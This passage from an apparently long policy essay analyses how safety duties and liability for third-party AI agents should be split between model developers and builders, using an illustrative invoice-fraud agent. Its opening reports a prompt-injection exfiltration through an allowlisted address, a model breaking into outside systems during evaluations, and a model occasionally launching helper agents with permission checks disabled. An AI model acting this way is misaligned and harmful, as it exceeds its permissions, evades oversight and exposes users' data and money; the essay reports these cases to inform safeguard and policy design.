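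Isolation can also fail. Researchers at PromptArmor hid instructions in an ordinary-looking file and got Claude Cowork to send private data out through an API address, according to SuperAlign. The sandbox allowed the connection because the address was on its allowlist, and the user received no request for approval. Anthropic warns builders about this weakness of allowlists.

The developers have also lost control of agents in their own testing. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude had reached the internet during tests involving outside companies' environments and broken into the systems of three organisations. The incidents show that the companies advising builders to isolate agents find it difficult too, but they happened in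 hacking experiments, so they don't give a failure rate for ordinary products such as Claude Code.

Sometimes the agent itself tries to get around a restriction. In Anthropic's internal use, Fable 5.1 very rarely started helper agents with permission checks turned off, to finish the user's task. This and similar behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. OpenAI seems to take the same risk seriously, since its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether the model respects Auto-review.

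### Users who switch protections off, and users who mean harm

Many people remove the safeguards themselves. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of its active command-line users had written a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking. In most cases, the rule allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

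Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Because this is a first-party product, Anthropic can change how millions of old settings work in one update. It can also make the safe choice convenient. At least one customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers to skip the checks.

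None of this helps when the user is the attacker, as when the espionage group GTG-1002 ran its campaign through Claude Code. Anthropic ran 61 malicious requests ten times each in Claude Code, and the model behind Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time. In another test, it refused 85.7% of harmful tasks on a desktop. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, so the rates for customers should be better. Anthropic's blocks on hacking requests also apply to third-party agents built on Fable, so first-party products probably have a smaller advantage against malicious users than against planted instructions.

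### What a builder can reproduce

Builders can copy the general design of Claude Code or Codex with published tools. It is much harder to copy the testing behind it.

| Protection in a first-party agent | What a builder can do |
|---|---|
| Sandbox with restricted files and network | Build one from a container and a proxy |
| Approval before protected actions | Write the check into the harness |
| Automatic reviewer | Use a second model, and measure its errors from scratch |
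| Scan for planted instructions | Use the API's scan for computer use, or write one for other tools |
| Updates after a new attack | Wait for the developer's update, or find and fix the problem alone |

A builder that offers its customers Claude Code itself can get auto mode with it. The bookkeeping company has its own harness, so it would need its own reviewer. In a weekend, the company could set up a second model that reads each proposed payment and answers yes or no. To learn whether this reviewer misses 7% of frauds or 81%, the company would need hundreds of realistic cases and someone who keeps inventing new ones. For its own testing, Anthropic had Apollo, Trajectory Labs and more than a thousand paid testers.

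The company does have one advantage over Claude Code, which has to assess almost anything a programmer might ask for. The invoice agent has only one dangerous action, and the company knows exactly what a normal payment looks like. Checking an account number against a list takes no judgement, and the check is as reliable after fifty payments as it is for the first.

Live supervision is harder to match. OpenAI can interrupt one of its always-on dots at any hour. The bookkeeping company could build a similar control, but it would also need either staff to respond to alerts at night or a rule that holds suspicious payments until morning, which is usually good enough for invoices.

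### What remains unknown about customers' agents

None of these tests compares a developer's product with a representative sample of agents that customers have built. Reco, a security company, ran attacks on Claude models in a customer-style agent, which resembles the invoice agent more than Claude Code does. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had almost identical safety scores, but Fable returned an empty reply 61% of the time, while Opus did so only 1% of the time and usually explained what was wrong. An empty reply stops the attack, but a harness that isn't designed for one can handle it incorrectly, as can happen with a refusal. Two builders could therefore get different results from models with similar safety scores.

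There is no good evidence on whether a typical third-party agent falls for attacks more often than the developer's own agent, or by how much. To find out, researchers would need to test the same model on the same tasks in several builders' harnesses and in the developer's product, and let attackers adapt to each one. They should also measure the damage, because an agent that is often fooled by fraudulent requests may still be unable to send money.

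Suppose 1,000 fraudulent emails each ask for $4,800. A well-tested first-party agent can pay any account and tries to pay one of them, so it loses $4,800. The invoice agent has weaker protection and tries to pay 50, but its harness holds every payment to a new account until the bookkeeper approves it. If she catches 49 of the 50, the two agents lose the same amount. If she does no better than Anthropic's testers, about 43 payments go through and the importer still owes its suppliers more than $200,000. If the harness refuses payments to new accounts, and only a person outside the agent can add an account after phoning the supplier, the agent can't send the fraudster anything by itself.

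## Who should carry the duty

Which company should install a safeguard depends on the safeguard. The bookkeeping company's best defence against the fraudulent invoice was a rule in its own harness, backed by a person who could phone the supplier. This seems to support the current arrangement, in which model developers leave most of the safety work on third-party agents to builders. But the bookkeeping company can't retrain the model, and it would struggle to write a good scan for planted instructions. Who should pay when a safeguard fails is partly a separate question.

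### The argument for delegation

The case for leaving the duty with builders has four premises:

1. The builder knows the task, the data and the end users.
2. The builder controls the harness, which carries out the agent's actions.
3. The builder profits from the deployment.
4. A safety duty should fall on whoever knows the risk, can reduce it and profits from taking it.

If all four premises hold, the builder should carry the duty. When Shavit and colleagues divided responsibilities in 2023, they based the division partly on what the builder knows. The premises fit the bookkeeping company fairly well, but none is true of the builder alone.

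### What builders know

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, argue that companies that train models probably lack the capacity or sector-specific knowledge to adapt them to many different uses. They count anyone who fine-tunes a model or builds software around it (scaffolding) as a downstream developer, which probably includes the company behind the invoice agent. That company knows what an ordinary supplier payment looks like. Anthropic or OpenAI would have to learn what one looks like in shipping, dentistry and every other trade whose firms use its API.

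A builder can know bookkeeping very well and never have heard of prompt injection. Williams and colleagues warn that downstream developers may be unable to find and reduce the risks they create if they know too little about the underlying model. Each builder also sees only its own customers. If a fraudster sends the same email to agents from 200 companies, each company sees one odd request, while the model's developer could notice the repeated text.

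One reply is that the developer can share what it knows without taking over the duty. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to give certain users information and documentation about those models. A developer could also warn builders about a current fraud. Sharing information works well for warnings but less well for skill, because a long security guide doesn't give a two-person company the people or skill to apply it. Even if such a company shouldn't sell an agent that moves money, its customers can't easily tell it from a competent seller, because so few builders publish their safeguards.

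### What builders control

A builder who controls the harness still cannot repair a defect in the model. If a model follows a planted instruction that a better-trained one would have ignored, only its developer can fix that weakness. A template bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, would treat the developer of a frontier model as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the model. Connecting a model to a mailbox and a payment tool is foreseeable when the developer publishes instructions for doing so.

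Defenders of delegation can reply that a builder doesn't need to repair a defect to contain it. A list of approved payees stops a payment to the fraudster whether the model acted on his email or misread a digit. The builder also chose the model, and some models resist planted instructions far better than others. This reply is good for actions that can be checked with a simple rule, but much weaker for the tax feature, because the harness can't use a list to check which deductions are correct.

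Sometimes neither company could have predicted the failure. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for agents, points out that a developer can't foresee which false statement a model will produce from a new input, and a user can't foresee which series of tool calls an agent will make in response to a vague instruction. A court that blamed only people who could foresee the exact failure might find nobody to blame. The paper proposes asking who controlled the means, who relied on whose expertise, and when someone departed from the shared undertaking. The main evidence would be the interaction log.

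In the invoice fraud, the log would show that the model accepted a stranger's claim as true and that the harness sent the payment without a check, so the model's developer and the builder would each bear some responsibility. The builder's log would be the most complete, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policy requires the builder to keep one.

### Who profits and who loses

The developer earns money from every request the agent sends, so the argument that whoever profits should carry the duty supports sharing it. Profit also matters less than who bears the losses. If the importer loses $4,800 and the bookkeeping company loses at most one customer, the company has little reason to spend money on prevention.

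The usage policy won't provide that reason either if the developer can rarely detect a breach, as with the tax feature. The usual reply is that competition will provide it instead, because customers leave companies whose agents lose their money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives this some theoretical support. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, and both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training. Competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

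However, Tsoy assumes that accidents hurt the firms responsible, through damaged reputations or regulatory penalties. That assumption may not hold for the bookkeeping company. If its clients bear the losses and never learn that a simple check would have prevented them, adding the check won't give the company a competitive advantage. Delegation therefore works much better when the builder pays for at least part of the damage.

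*Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. These may be different companies. A bookkeeping company that builds an agent through an API is best placed to stop a wrong payment, but if one email led the agent to empty hundreds of clients' accounts, only the model's developer might be able to afford the compensation.

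### Finding the cheapest preventer

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes from Steven Shavell's economic work on accident law the principle that liability should fall on the party that can reduce the expected harm at the least cost. This test is more practical than asking who seems most responsible.

Suppose 5,000 builders sell invoice agents based on the same developer's model. Without safeguards, planted instructions would cost each builder's clients a combined $10,000 a year, or $50 million across all builders. The table compares two safeguards, and all the numbers are illustrative.

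| Safeguard | Who provides it | Yearly cost | Losses prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan for planted instructions | The developer, once for everyone | $10 million | 70%, or $35 million | $25 million |
| Scan for planted instructions | Each builder, for $30,000 | $150 million | 40%, or $20 million | −$130 million |
| Payee list with phone checks | The developer, for $5,000 per builder | $25 million | 30%, or $15 million | −$10 million |
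| Payee list with phone checks | Each builder, for $2,000 | $10 million | 90%, or $45 million | $35 million |

A scan does much the same job for every customer, and the developer has more attacks to learn from than a builder does. A builder that wrote its own scan would spend $30,000 to save $4,000. If the developer assigned this duty to builders, sensible builders would ignore it and there would be no scan.

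The payee list depends on knowing each importer's genuine suppliers. The bookkeeping company already has this information. To maintain the list centrally, the developer would have to collect that information from every importer and keep it up to date, and the list would often be wrong.

Each safeguard is worth less when the other is in place. If every builder keeps a payee list, only $5 million of losses remain, and a scan that costs $10 million would prevent $3.5 million. If only half of the builders keep a list, $27.5 million of losses remain, and the scan would prevent about $19 million. The scan is worth its cost only if fewer than roughly 79% of builders keep a list. Poor compliance is therefore a reason for the developer to do more itself, as well as a reason to punish the builders who don't comply.

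Sometimes the end user can prevent a loss most easily. Only someone at the importer can decide which bank account to connect, or recognise the chair maker's voice on the phone. A rule that compensated the importer for every loss would give it less reason to take these precautions.

### General and local safety work

Tsoy's model includes a formula for comparing general and local safety work. The effective amount of safety training behind a firm's agent is

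*k* + (*n* + 1)^*ρ*

where *k* is the number of training examples the firm collects, *n* is the number the provider collects, and *ρ* is a number that reflects how useful general examples are for the firm's own task. With an illustrative *ρ* of 0.5, 9,999 examples from the provider help each firm as much as 100 of its own. If every example costs the same, it is cheaper for the provider to do this work once about 100 firms use the model. Giving each firm the equivalent of 200 local examples would take the provider almost 40,000, so central work would then be cheaper only with about 200 firms or more. The formula concerns everyday errors that more training can reduce, such as unqualified advice, and not catastrophic risks.

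Even when the provider can do the work most cheaply, Tsoy finds that it may underinvest because the fees it negotiates don't fully compensate it for the benefit to everyone else. A minimum safety standard for either the provider or the firms raises investment in the model, but a strict one cuts profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which a weak safety rule that applies only to the specialists who adapt an AI system can make the system less safe. This is probably because the original developer does less when it knows the specialists must make up the difference. Tsoy's model does not produce this effect, so the danger is far from certain. Tsoy attributes the difference to how the two models treat investment costs, competition and bargaining. In the model where the weak rule backfired,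 suitable standards for both sides did better than regulating one side alone.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reaches a similar conclusion about liability. When several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them with nothing to lose encourages that party to spend too little on prevention. By the table's figures, a $2,000 payee list prevents $9,000 of losses, so the list is worth buying for a builder who bears more than about 22% of those losses.

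### What contracts can and cannot do

A developer and a builder can agree how to divide losses between them. A disclaimer narrows what the developer promises, and a liability cap limits what the builder can recover from it. An indemnity requires one company to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other. In another model bill, also from July 2026, the Future of Life Institute asserts that frontier developers routinely use contracts with other businesses to shield themselves. The institute is an advocacy group, but Anthropic's sentence making users responsible for the agents they "build or deploy" also shifts responsibility towards builders, though it isn't an indemnity.

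None of these clauses binds someone who didn't sign the contract. Suppose a small upholsterer also supplies the importer. The fraudster's email gets the invoice agent to send him the upholsterer's confidential documents, and he uses them to steal $90,000 from the upholsterer. A court finds the bookkeeping company 70% responsible and the model's developer 30%. The developer's contract requires the bookkeeping company to indemnify the developer against such claims.

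The upholsterer can recover $63,000 from the bookkeeping company and $27,000 from the developer. The developer then bills the bookkeeping company for that $27,000. The bookkeeping company bears the whole loss, but the upholsterer still receives $90,000.

If the bookkeeping company has only $20,000, how much the upholsterer can collect depends on the rule for shared liability. Under joint and several liability, each responsible company owes the full amount, so the upholsterer can collect the missing $70,000 from the developer. If each company owes only its own share, the upholsterer gets at most $47,000. The indemnity is then worth little to the developer, and it might hurt the upholsterer by making the developer another creditor of a company with almost no money.

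The importer is in a different position because it accepted the bookkeeping company's terms. If those terms cap the company's liability at one month's fee of $60, the importer may recover only $60 of its $4,800, unless a court refuses to enforce the cap.

### Whether outsiders have a claim

A contract between two companies does not remove the upholsterer's claim, but the upholsterer still has to prove it. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that US courts have few precedents on who pays when an agent causes damage or how careful its developer must be. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, writes that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, says an agent could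 do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and current law might hold nobody responsible.

Courts may also have to decide what to do with blame that people place on the AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), mock jurors assigned 15% of the fault to the AI system. Software can't pay damages, so one of the other parties has to absorb that share. If the law treats the agent like an employee, the company that deployed it takes the whole 15%, which would raise its share in the study from 40% to 55%. If the share falls on the victim instead, a victim with a $90,000 loss receives $13,500 less.

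European law is clearer in some respects. The EU will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, so a victim won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But only natural persons can claim compensation under these rules, which leaves out companies such as the importer. The EU also withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this has left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain from developer to user.

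In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Schneier notes in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the court rejected the defence that users can check the information themselves. Google publishes those summaries in its own product, so the ruling doesn't settle who is liable for a third-party agent. But it suggests that a company can't always escape liability by telling other people to review its AI's output.

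### The SAFE AI Act and rival bills

Members of the US Congress have proposed to settle some of these questions by law. The most ambitious proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of it on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

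The upholsterer would benefit most clearly from this clause, because it is a third party and neither the importer nor the bookkeeping company wanted the agent to give away its documents. It could claim against a company with billions of dollars, whatever the builder's contract said about indemnities. The importer's position is less certain, because a company whose own agent made the payment may not count as a third party. Much would also depend on the meaning of "unintended", since the fraudster did intend what the agent did. If his intention counted, the clause would not cover most prompt injections.

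Such a clause would give developers a strong reason to care about harnesses, which they now mostly advise on. They might train their models better, refuse to supply builders who don't set payment limits, or raise prices to cover the claims. An extension of Tsoy's model that makes the provider liable gives results similar to the original's, and in one case the provider passes the cost on through higher fees. A general price increase would be unfair to careful builders, who would pay for the accidents of careless ones.

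Making the developer alone fully liable would also give the builder less reason to keep a payee list. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill addresses this by letting victims recover from developers, distributors and deployers jointly, and basing each company's final share on its contribution to the harm. It would also void contracts that push a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses, which would protect small builders from terms they can't negotiate. But the developer would have to rely on a court to make a careless builder pay its share.

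Several other proposals would also strengthen claims against developers:

- **The CLAIM Act**, a discussion draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, as Stanciuc reports. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue.
- **A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy** would make both developers and the operators of agents liable for hacking incidents, under criminal as well as civil law, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
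- **The AI LEAD Act** of 2025 would make developers liable for defective design and failure to warn, among other grounds. The National Law Review adds that deployers could be liable if they substantially modify a system, and that developers could not enforce terms that unreasonably restrict their liability.

A law about "developers" may also cover builders. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the AI LEAD Act defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered product. The bookkeeping company designed and coded the invoice agent, so it could well be a developer. A broader Senate proposal would also treat deployers who substantially modify a product as developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. That proposal expressly covers financial harm, which matters here because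 the invoice agent's worst mistakes would be wrong payments.

Liability also comes too late for some harms. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that liability for frontier AI is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse. He calls for public institutions or neutral experts to check developers' precautions beforehand. This argument is strongest for disasters that no company could afford to compensate. A fraudulent $4,800 payment is small enough for a court to remedy, although suing may cost more than the payment.

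### Safer defaults

A developer can help careless builders a lot without taking any responsibility away from them. Google could change its sample code to wait for an answer before continuing past a warning, as Google Cloud's sample code already does. Anthropic could ship its simplified agent loop with a confirmation step before payments and deletions. The developer does this work once, and every builder who copies the code benefits.

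The main drawback of a default confirmation step is that it will annoy end users if it appears too often, and builders will then remove it. Some builders also need unusual permissions for good reasons, so they must be able to change the default. But deleting the step is a decision that a court or an auditor can examine later, and the builder can't say they were following the example, as they could if they had copied unsafe code.

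### Certification, audits and conditions on access

Stronger schemes would require builders to prove they have taken precautions. These schemes cost more, and much of the cost doesn't depend on the builder's size. If a certificate cost $15,000 a year, a company with sales of $200,000 would spend 7.5% of its revenue on it, while one with sales of $50 million would spend only 0.03%. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation can burden smaller companies disproportionately, and that a single set of rules is unlikely to suit so many different builders. They suggest preparing targeted obligations for those who can raise risks to an unacceptable level.

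A sensible scheme would therefore base the certificate requirement on what the agent can do. An agent that can send payments to new accounts on behalf of 2,000 clients would need a certificate, while one that only drafts replies for a person to send would not. A small company could avoid the expense of certification by narrowing its agent's permissions, which would also make the agent safer.

If Anthropic and OpenAI issued the certificates, they would be deciding whether competitors to their own agents could enter the market. They could make the tests slow or expensive and give safety reasons that outsiders would find hard to dispute. An independent certifier would reduce this conflict of interest, although builders who pay for their own certificates may look for a lenient certifier.

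Audits can reveal that reviews are missing when API traffic doesn't. But an auditor checking the bookkeeping company's tax feature would need to see people's incomes and deductions. The company could remove names from the records, or hire an auditor who tells the developer only whether the reviews took place. The auditor would still need to confirm that the records were genuine, perhaps by speaking to a few of the accountants. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. That deadline applies to the companies that train the models, not to their thousands of customers.

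A developer could also require builders to demonstrate their safeguards before giving them access to certain capabilities. Its programmes for security testers already involve approval, but they rely partly on applicants' own statements. For an agent that makes payments, the developer could send a test version an invoice with a changed account number and see whether the harness pauses. This test would be easy to automate and would require no customer data. A builder could pass and later remove the safeguard, so the developer would need to repeat the test without warning. Even then, the test would cover only the version the builder chose to connect.

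If demonstrations became strict, some builders would leave for a developer that asked for less or for an open-weight model. A legal requirement for every developer would remove the first option, but it could favour the largest developers, which can most easily afford the tests. Williams and colleagues also worry that developers who must answer for their customers' modifications may become too restrictive and stifle useful products.

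### Mandatory incident reports

Incident reports would help the developer deal with problems that no builder can solve alone. If the bookkeeping company reports a fraudulent email and 40 other builders report similar ones, the developer can train its model against them and warn everyone else.

The SAFE AI Act would require frontier developers to report incidents and would let states set stricter requirements, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). But a developer can't report an incident it doesn't know about, so a useful system would also need reports from builders. Williams and colleagues consider this obligation for downstream developers.

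Builders would have reasons to stay silent, since a report could upset customers and give an injured outsider evidence for a lawsuit. Lawmakers could keep reports confidential or limit their use in court, but this would make it harder for the upholsterer to learn why it lost $90,000. A reasonable compromise would let the authorities publish the method of attack without the builder's name, and still let a victim obtain the builder's logs through the courts.

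If builders had to report every planted instruction, including those the agent ignored, the useful reports would be hard to find among thousands of failed attempts. A reporting threshold of, for example, $100,000 per incident would keep the number of reports manageable, but it would miss a fraudster who steals $4,800 from each of 300 importers, or $1.44 million in all. Builders could instead report large losses within days and send monthly totals of small ones, grouped by method, so that the developer could spot patterns no single builder could see.
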